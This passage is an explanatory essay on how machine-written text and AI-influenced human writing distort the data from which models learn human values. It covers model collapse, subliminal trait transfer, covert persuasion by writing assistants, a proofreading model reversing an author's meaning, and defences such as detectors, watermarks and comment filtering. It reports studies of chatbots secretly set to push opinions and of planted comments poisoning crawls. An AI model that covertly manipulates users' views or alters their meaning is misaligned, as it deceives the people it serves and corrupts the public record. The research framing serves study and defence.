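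The researchers produced the continuations with beam search, which looks for a highly probable passage instead of drawing one at random. This is a form of sharpening, so the experiment probably lost variety faster than it would have with random sampling. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in every generation, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the usual experiment was unrealistic because each generation's text replaced everything before it. On the web, new text joins the old. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates noisy data for the next. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

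replacement: c × n

accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c × π²/6

After ten generations, the squared error is ten times the original if each new batch of data replaces the last, but only 1.55 times if the batches accumulate, and with accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64 times. This is because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² of the original squared error, and the sum of these terms is finite.

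The same reasoning applies to the 100 documents about a policy. If each generation adds 100 documents and the old ones are kept, about 98 percent of the expected variety remains, no matter how many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories with replacement, but stayed as good or improved with accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so the test shows the value of keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it, but provides little evidence about the variety of human writing. Average prediction scores can also hide the loss of rare features. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

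The π²/6 bound applies to random errors, which partly cancel out, whereas sharpening pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose 30 percent of the original documents are opposed, and each generation adds as many documents as the original collection had, written by a model that sharpens with a power of 1.5. The opposed share of the whole collection falls to 21 percent after three additions and 14 percent after nine. Replacement would leave only 5 percent after three generations, so adding documents slows the decline, but the decline continues as the original documents become a smaller part of the collection.

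New human writing can stop the decline. Suppose 30 percent of people keep opposing the policy and writing about it, and a fixed part of each generation's training text comes from them. The opposed share then settles at a level that depends on how much of the text is machine-written.

| Machine-written share of each generation's text | Where the opposed share settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 27% |
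| 50% | 21% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

At a quarter, the error is three points and stays there. Most of the damage comes after machine text passes half.

### When a small share still does harm

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether a model's error keeps growing, so they don't count a constant error of three points as collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask instead whether a developer can eliminate the error by collecting more data. They prove that in linear regression this is impossible if a fixed share of the data is synthetic and differs systematically from the real data, and they say that as little as 1 percent can be enough.

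If 60 percent of people favour a policy, and 1 percent of the documents come from a model that always favours it, the learner's estimate is 60.4 percent. The estimate stays the same even if the collection grows a thousandfold in the same proportions.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' model, with plenty of data, the error floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so a 1 percent share leaves a floor one ten-thousandth as high as training entirely on synthetic data would. Such a small share matters only when a developer has so much data that every other source of error is even smaller. They also find that synthetic data often harms larger models more, although this trend can reverse beyond a certain model size relative to the amount of data.

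Later theory suggests that how developers combine the two kinds of text also matters. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that training on a mixture leaves an error floor, which a simple two-stage procedure removes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the chain leads back only to stable sources. It collapses if any of its text comes, even indirectly, from models that have no such source.

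### Which case is closest to current practice

Schaeffer and colleagues describe real pretraining as accumulation, in which developers keep old data as they add new data. The share of human text falls, but filtering improves and corpora grow much larger. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third version on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic decline is unlikely. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) likewise contrasts inevitable collapse when new data replaces old with stability when data accumulates. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse within a few generations typically requires too little fresh real data.

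About a quarter of web pages contain machine text, so the second row of the table is probably the best rough guide for a subject with a long human record. The outlook is worse for new subjects. If a controversy began last year, developers have no older documents to accumulate, and models may have written most of what exists. Even a developer who kept every page ever crawled could be close to the replacement case on that question.

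Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare content even under realistic conditions, and the harm often to fall on minority groups. They say nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly. The proofs that accumulation is safe concern average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no work connecting the other definitions of collapse to whether data accumulate. For models learning human values, this is the main gap in the reassuring results.

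*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity among models reduces the narrowing of ideas, so the web's mix of output from many different models should help. That mix can't do much to correct slants that most models share.

### Synthetic text that developers make on purpose

Developers still generate text for training, which suggests that not all machine text ruins a model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of pretraining on synthetic text at large scale. Mixing natural web text with rephrased web pages did not make the models worse. Adding textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often did, even when most of the mixture was natural text, and especially when there was little training data.

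The difference makes sense, because a rephrased page still contains what its human author said, while a machine-written textbook contains only what the model already knew or made up. The same probably holds for opinions. When Graf and colleagues planted claims that one company's product was better than another's, about two-thirds survived rewriting. Sincere human opinions may survive at a similar rate, which would make rephrased text usable evidence, though with a good deal missing. *Demystifying Synthetic Data* measured how well models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing loses some opinions more than others.

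The documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues used are another counterexample to inevitable decline, though they aren't evidence of what people want.

### Experiments on bias and opinion

Most experiments on model collapse measure the quality of the text. The few that measure bias or opinion suggest that these can change first.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained models on synthetic text and tested whether they could identify people's occupations from short biographies. It tracked the equal-opportunity gap, the difference in a model's rate of correct answers between men and women in the same profession. In models trained repeatedly on human text, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13. In models trained on synthetic text, it generally grew over successive rounds of training, reaching between 14 and 20 depending on the method. The gap grew before scores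 on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, fell significantly, so a developer who watched only MMLU would have missed the problem.

Repeated training can make text more neutral instead of pushing it further toward the majority's view. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), small models trained on political tweets wrote new ones to train the next generation. The tweets stayed political, but a growing proportion were neutral and fewer were strongly partisan. A learner that saw only the last generation's tweets would infer that people still talk about politics but no longer feel strongly about it. Sharpening favours the most typical text, which on a divisive subject may express a bland position that few people hold.

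Repeated training can also remove words people need to describe themselves. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) recalls her own experiment in which machine translation systems far too often translated the English word "president" into French as the masculine *président* rather than the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training on such translations, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. The form had been rare, but French has no other standard way to say that a group of presidents are all women.

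### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In all these cases, a careful reader could in principle find the distortion in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect where this is impossible, which they call subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthused about cats.

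Under Bayes' rule, the numbers are no evidence of what anyone values, because how people feel about cats doesn't affect whether they write 845 or 846. Training on the numbers still changes the student model's preferences. Removing every opinion from the training text would not prevent this.

Other researchers have confirmed the effect and found limits to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the central result, but the strength of the effect varied with the trait, task and model, and one model, Ministral, showed no effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that preferences for animals passed through eight new kinds of training task. It also presents a method that detects and blocks the transfer without harming performance on the task.

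The most important limit is that the teacher and student seem to need the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. With OLMo as the teacher, Qwen named the cat 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. Dogs and tigers did no better, and using Qwen as the teacher failed too. When the teacher and student share a base model, the traits that pass to the student are those that researchers can also produce by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The student apparently learns to reproduce that pattern, which would mean little in a different model.

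Researchers disagree about how general the effect is even within one family of models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The results on the eight new tasks don't rule this out, because those experiments also used LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

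Text from the open web is unlikely to pass on traits through subliminal learning, because it comes from many different models and is mixed with human writing. The risk is higher when a developer fine-tunes a base model on the output of another model built on the same base. Even then, the evidence so far mostly concerns simple traits such as a favourite animal, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that its measurements come from tightly controlled kinds of data and would need to be extended to cover ordinary prose.

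## When models change the people who write

A perfect detector of machine text would stop developers from accidentally training on model output, but it would not filter out what people write after a model has influenced them. A resident might ask a chatbot about a proposed bypass, come away opposed to it, and write a sincere letter to the local paper without any help. A learner that has already absorbed the chatbot's view would count the same opinion twice if it treated the letter as independent support.

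Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, place this loop "one step upstream, in people", whereas model collapse is a loop in the data. Developers can keep old text, filter out machine text and pay people for new writing, but these steps don't make today's writers independent of models again. Old text stays independent of them, but a learner can't use it to find out what people want now. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often people let a model decide for them, since most studies measure willingness or self-reported use.

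### How an opinion comes back as confirmation

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what happens if the loop keeps running. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, people make new, noisy observations of it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own observations.

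How much a belief counts depends on how confident its holder is and how far the listener trusts them. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. Each belief therefore comes back to its owner as apparent confirmation. The group locks in a false belief when

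(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold the echoes fade and everyone eventually reaches the truth, but above it they grow faster than new evidence arrives. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.2, the product is 4, so after five trips through the AI the group has counted an early observation more than a thousand times and the newest one once. If the early observations are wrong, later ones can't correct them.

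With 100 people, any trust above 0.1 is enough for lock-in. The threshold is this low because the AI's total trust grows with the number of people it hears from. If that total were fixed at 1, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The mathematical model also assumes a single right answer, which suits facts better than values. For values, the nearest equivalent is a community that settles on a preference its members' own experience would not have led them to.

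People give an AI's answers some weight. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer in 33 percent of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words. A small OpenAI model played 100 agents who disagreed about four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised the agents' opinions, which the agents consulted before revising their views. On all four questions, the agents converged near one end of the scale. The agents were copies of one model, trusted the authority as instructed and received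 no outside news, so they had far more reason to converge than people do.

### What chatbot users wrote after each update

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts in users' messages tended to be. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

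If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates the researchers could test, one to GPT-4 and two to GPT-3.5. Other measures mostly agreed for the first two updates but were mixed for the last GPT-3.5 update. Over the whole year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six measures pointed downward after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

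The fall could have other causes. The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly on the same dates, and with only three dates, a news event or the start of a school term could coincide with one. Some users may have moved certain tasks from one model to another. People's later messages in a conversation also respond to the model's earlier answers, so a version with more uniform answers would get more uniform follow-up questions without changing anyone's beliefs.

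Even if the updates did cause the fall, that would not establish the loop, because a developer could narrow what users type just by changing the style of the answers. Researchers would also have to show that the new version learned its narrower views from people whom the old one had influenced. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and would like randomised experiments, which they think AI companies are best placed to run.

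### Writing with an assistant

Experiments on writing can separate a model's effect on what people write from its effect on what they think, because researchers can compare people's writing with the opinions they report. Chatbot logs mix the two effects together. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue for one side.

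The posts moved towards the assistant's side by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Overall, opinions moved by about a fifth of a standard deviation, whichever side the assistant took. A learner trained on the posts would therefore detect a real change of opinion but greatly overestimate it. Most people didn't notice the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

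Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions about standardised testing shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions. Those participants typed every word themselves, so a detector would correctly classify their essays as human-written. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

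An assistant can also distort the record without changing anyone's mind. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote about political proposals and then edited a chatbot's version until it reflected their opinion. They left the chatbot's paragraph unchanged in 77 percent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 percent. Readers who didn't know how each paragraph was written judged the writers of the assisted ones 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales of 0 to 100.

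The increase in confidence was 18.3 points for writers who seemed unsure in their own words, but only 2.6 points for those who already seemed sure. Like the advice to drop hedges, this makes firm and tentative opinions harder to tell apart. In a follow-up, warning writers about such distortions did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models made essays more neutral. When 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, neutral essays were nearly 70 percent more common among those who relied heavily on a model. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write. The models in Röttger and colleagues' study were always given the writer's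 position, which may be why they exaggerated it instead of hedging.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had models edit student essays from 2021. One student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A Claude model, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed the "perhaps". Even when a model is asked only to proofread a text, it may change the author's meaning.

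Autocomplete suggestions can also make people from different cultures write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short pieces about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of the pieces written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them.

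The model's suggestions for festivals often began with Christmas. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote more about family gatherings and gifts. Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse, but the difference was small. The significance tests also overstate how certain it is, because they treated thousands of overlapping pairs of essays as independent.

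These pieces contained the assistant's own words, so they don't show that people keep writing this way without it. There is some evidence that phrasing carries over. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research showing that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. This change in vocabulary doesn't show that speakers' opinions changed too.

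### Covert persuasion and slow drift

Writing a post with a biased assistant makes someone think about the issue for several minutes, but in ordinary use, a model's slant on a policy appears only when the policy comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this occasional exposure with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

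| Influence | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Writing one post with a biased assistant (Jakesch and colleagues) | about 0.2 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 |
| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 |

On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot had an effect equivalent to 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly notes that models now out-persuade champion debaters in experiments, but he finds no evidence of such persuasion outside them.

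The result makes it unlikely that a hidden slant would quickly shift the written record, but it is weaker evidence about slow drift. If the covert effect kept accumulating at the same rate, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations in a year, roughly the effect of Jakesch and colleagues' assistant. If half of the accumulated effect faded every eight weeks, it would never exceed 0.07. Some effects of open conversations last for weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

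The covert chatbot also argued against each person's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A popular model with its own slant would push everyone the same way, so its effects would not cancel out in the average.

Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain why the covert effect was so small. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which 61 percent of participants chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it, and only 18 percent detected the persuasion. In that experiment, the whole conversation was about the choice the chatbot was trying to influence. The main risk to the record may therefore come from conversations in which people ask a model to discuss an issue or help them write about it, rather than from occasional remarks in other conversations.

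### When a change of mind is legitimate

If a model openly persuades people and they then write what they now believe, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Books, teachers and arguments have always changed what people value. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many readers against slavery, and a learner that read their later letters would correctly conclude that they opposed it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make a similar comparison with the printing press, but point out that models work faster, on a larger scale and mostly in private. A learner needs some way to tell legitimate change from manipulation, and researchers and philosophers have proposed several tests.

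One way to judge influence is by its method. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. The writing assistants do badly on this test. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed people only a list of the assistant's arguments, opinions moved less than when people wrote with the assistant, so the arguments can't account for the whole effect.

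In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A test based on reasons therefore also has to check whether the reasons are true.

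Another test of whether an influence is legitimate is whether it survives disclosure, since people who know that someone is trying to persuade them can allow for it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade less when they disclose their intent, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning also helped. But in the writing experiments, warning people about the assistant's bias made no difference. The assistant's influence survived disclosure because people couldn't resist it, so surviving disclosure is not enough to make an influence legitimate.

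In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether people would have resisted a change if they had paid attention to how it came about. This test respects their own judgement, but the influence may have changed that judgement too. A religious convert may be grateful for a process that their earlier self would have resisted. People can also be inconsistent, as when most writers in Röttger and colleagues' study didn't want a model to make them seem more extreme, yet regularly approved paragraphs that did.

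Bayes' rule suggests checking whether a person's new opinion depended on the person at all. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant moved people about equally far towards either side. If someone's new opinion depends mainly on which assistant they got, it is good evidence of what they think today but poor evidence of what they would think after hearing both sides. Which of these two opinions a machine should act on is a moral question that collecting more text won't settle.

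### Predictions that make themselves true

A learner that also advises people can become accurate by changing their views. Suppose half the public supports a policy, but a learner wrongly estimates support at 60 percent and reports that figure to its users. In each round, support moves a tenth of the way towards the estimate. The learner then reads what people have written and closes half of the remaining gap between its estimate and actual support. Support and the estimate converge at about 52 percent. If the learner closes only a tenth of the gap each time, they converge at about 55 percent.

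In both cases, the final estimate is correct, so a developer who checked it against an honest survey would find no error. But in the second case, people's values have moved more than halfway toward the original mistaken estimate.

The learner in this example has no goal of changing people, but the risk is greater when training rewards a machine for the responses it gets from them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that algorithms trained to maximise clicks learn to make users more predictable and so easier to please. Preference optimisation may create a similar problem, since raters who use chatbots every day may learn from them what a good answer looks like. Qiu and colleagues point out that current training methods treat human feedback as something the model can't influence.

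A survey of the whole public can't show whether a model learned what people wanted or changed what they wanted. Comparing people who use the model with similar people who don't could show this, but only while there are still enough people whom models haven't influenced, directly or through others.

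## Ways to keep the record usable

The simplest remedy is to rely on older text, written by people whom models hadn't influenced. Such people may become hard to find, but archives already hold a great deal of their writing.

### Date limits

A developer can exclude text from after a certain date. The natural cutoff for avoiding machine writing is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because anyone can backdate a page, the date of an archived copy is safer to use than the date on the page itself. For example, nobody outside Common Crawl can add a page to its 2021 snapshots.

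A corpus from before 2022 excludes nearly all machine text, along with whatever people wrote under a chatbot's influence. It still contains scripted news and lacks what censors deleted. It also has nothing on newer subjects, so a learner limited to it can't find out what anyone thinks of a bypass first proposed in 2024.

Models trained only on text from before a set date already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of them, including one with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers built it this way so that a model asked to forecast events could not already have read about them. Putting the same moral questions to the 2021 and 2024 versions would show how far the answers had moved, but not whether people had changed their minds or machine text had changed the corpus.

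Other researchers have gone back much further. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1914. Both teams relied on software that reads scanned pages, which makes mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' tests, a model trained on the software's uncorrected text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to about 70 percent. The 1913 model correctly answered 43 percent of a set of easy science questions, compared with 77 percent for a smaller modern model.

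Date limits also let in some later text, because libraries misdate documents and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Talkie's answers correctly identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and partly reflect the later division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' credits, but they still consider it hard to keep out all later information.

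For a value learner, the larger problem is that old text teaches old morals. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend its users. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to guess how a model would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Half guessed Talkie's answers and half GPT-5.5's. Before and after, participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

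Participants evidently found the old views worse than they had expected. But the researchers had picked 12 questions from about 420, partly because they were moral questions that people could argue about in both periods. Yakura and colleagues also warn that such a model does not show what people of the time believed. Almost 98 percent of the 1913 model's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, while trial records from London's Old Bailey, which preserve some ordinary speech, make up 0.07 percent. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can write as someone from a given period, adds that modelling old texts may not capture how their writers thought.

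A date-limited model is therefore more useful as a baseline for newer models than as a guide to what anyone wants now.

### Removing machine text

A developer who wants recent text can run a detector over it and delete the pages it flags. Suppose a quarter of the pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 72 percent of those and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human pages. The two rates come from separate tests of Open Pangram on English text. Deletion would cut the machine-written share from 25 percent to about 9 percent. In the earlier example of a view that 30 percent of people hold and models understate, the lasting error would shrink from three points to less than one.

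In other languages, the same detector catches only about half as much machine text, so deleting what it flags would leave a record that is about 18 percent machine text, even if it wrongly flagged no more human writing than it does in English.

Deletion can also introduce bias. People who write in a second language probably ask chatbots for help more often than native speakers do, so deleting all text that a model wrote or edited would remove a larger share of their opinions. It would remove a tenant's complaint about a landlord because a chatbot had corrected it, but miss machine text that a campaigner had disguised with software. Giving flagged pages less weight would do less damage than deleting them. Neither measure addresses propaganda that people wrote without a model.

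### Watermarks and signatures

Developers can watermark their models' output so that detectors don't have to guess from style. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red" before the model chooses each token. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more green tokens than expected by chance.

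In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 will be green by chance. If the watermark raises the green share to 65 percent, a machine text of the same length will have about 130, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would have that many. In 50 tokens, the watermark produces about 33 green tokens, and roughly one human text in 60 would have at least that many. Editing also weakens the signal. Replacing half the words in the 200-token text reduces the count to 115 at most, which about one human text in 50 would reach.

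Watermarks are now close to a legal requirement in the European Union. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to show compliance.

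Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code requires a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The arithmetic above suggests why, but the threshold exempts most comments. Those that Graf and colleagues inserted into archived pages averaged about 50 tokens. Companies must also offer a way to check for their watermarks, in principle for free, and make these tools work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, a developer may have to run each company's detector separately.

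In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) exempts spelling and grammar correction, translation and computer code from marking. Summaries and rewrites that change the meaning of a text must be marked. This suits value learning fairly well, because a tenant's complaint still expresses the tenant's opinion after its grammar is corrected. But a state broadcaster can have a model translate its articles into thirty languages without marking any of the translations. A proofreading tool can also change the meaning by accident, as when the Claude model in Abdulhai and colleagues' study reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars. The exemption doesn't cover such a change, but a company that leaves all proofreading unmarked won't notice it.

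Since 1 September 2025, China has required machine-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check the metadata and label posts that look machine-made but carry no declaration. Metadata works better for pictures than for text, because text loses it when copied and pasted. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

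Both systems work best when nobody is trying to evade them. A dog-walking business has no reason to remove a watermark from its home page, and businesses like it produce much of the web's machine text. But a campaigner can run a freely downloadable model with the watermark turned off. The European duty reached older systems only this month, so it is too early to say how much of the web carries a readable mark.

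A mark also leaves out much of what a value learner needs. The European Commission states that the marking duty concerns how someone made a text, not who made it, and that marking should not involve processing information about the creator. This protects privacy, but a learner can't tell from the marks whether 250 watermarked essays came from one advocate or from 250 people.

Digital signatures can identify a text's source. An author signs a text with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures would expose the fake encyclopaedias that the Social Design Agency put online, if learners checked for the real Wikipedia's key. Signatures can't show that the signer wrote the text without a model, or stop one person from holding many keys.

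Even if outsiders knew where all the training text came from, they could not trace a model's opinion back to its sources. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe that problem as largely unsolved, partly because commercial developers don't disclose what they train on.

### Comments and page snapshots

Some of the cheapest planted text arrives in comment sections, where it inherits the good reputation of the article above it. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the way developers process web pages:

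1. Extract comments separately from the article, then either drop them or apply stricter filters to them.
2. Flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
3. Compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls, and treat pages with new comments as higher risk.

The first two should catch planted comments regardless of their content, which filters that judge whole pages can't do. The third would work well against a sudden campaign. If thousands of articles from 2015 all gain a comment about Citroën between March and June, the campaign would be detectable even if no single comment looked suspicious.

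None of the three proposals addresses text that was already on the page at the first crawl, or websites the attacker owns, such as those in the Pravda network. A filter that dropped every late comment would also remove real reactions to events, because ordinary readers comment on old articles too, especially when an old story returns to the news. Graf and colleagues did not test any of the proposals. They also point out that publishing filters, as the makers of open corpora do, makes it easier for attackers to practise getting past them.

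Dropping all comments would be a serious loss for value learning, because comment sections are one of the few parts of a crawl where people who don't write articles say what they want. Handling comments separately is better, since a developer who knows which text comes from comments can group it by account and look for repetition. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast each one can post. WordPress and similar platforms host a large share of the pages with comments, so a few companies could make most of these changes.

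### Filtering by source

Developers can exclude publishers they can identify as sources of distortion. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. The team first blocked web domains on lists of propaganda outlets, including sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts. The remaining text still contained strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step deleted about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

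The second step probably caught much that the first missed, because a state's wording can spread far beyond its own websites, as Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language text.

But a cluster groups documents by subject, whichever side they take. Deleting the Russian documents on war removes the Kremlin's articles, but also those by Russians who oppose the war and Ukrainians who describe it in Russian. Deleting the LGBT clusters removes attacks on gay people along with what gay Russian speakers have written about their own lives. If 80 percent of a cluster is propaganda, deleting it also removes the dissenting 20 percent, which matters most for learning values because censorship has already made such documents scarce. The model must then answer questions on these subjects mostly from text in other languages, whose writers have other views, so whoever writes the filter in effect chooses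 the values the model learns.

Tilde would presumably argue that leaving the text in is also a choice. A corpus that the Kremlin has flooded and censored isn't neutral, and a company building a model for Latvian and Ukrainian users has good reason not to pass on that bias. That seems right for a model meant to write well in small languages, but the argument is weaker for one meant to learn what Russian speakers want. The five benchmarks in *TildeOpen LLM* cover grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so they don't show whether the filter changed the opinions the model expresses.

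Filtering texts by how they were produced gives the developer less power over the values a model learns than filtering them by subject. A developer could count many copies of a scripted article as one document, or remove sites that impersonate others, without taking a position on the war they cover. If the developer published a list of what it removed, outsiders could object, but the list would also help propagandists.

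### Counting authors instead of documents

If the learner counts each author once, someone who publishes 250 documents gains no extra influence. A developer could approximate this in training by giving each of an author's n documents a weight of 1/n. This addresses the sincere advocate, who distorts the record only by writing so much, and nobody has to judge the advocate's opinions.

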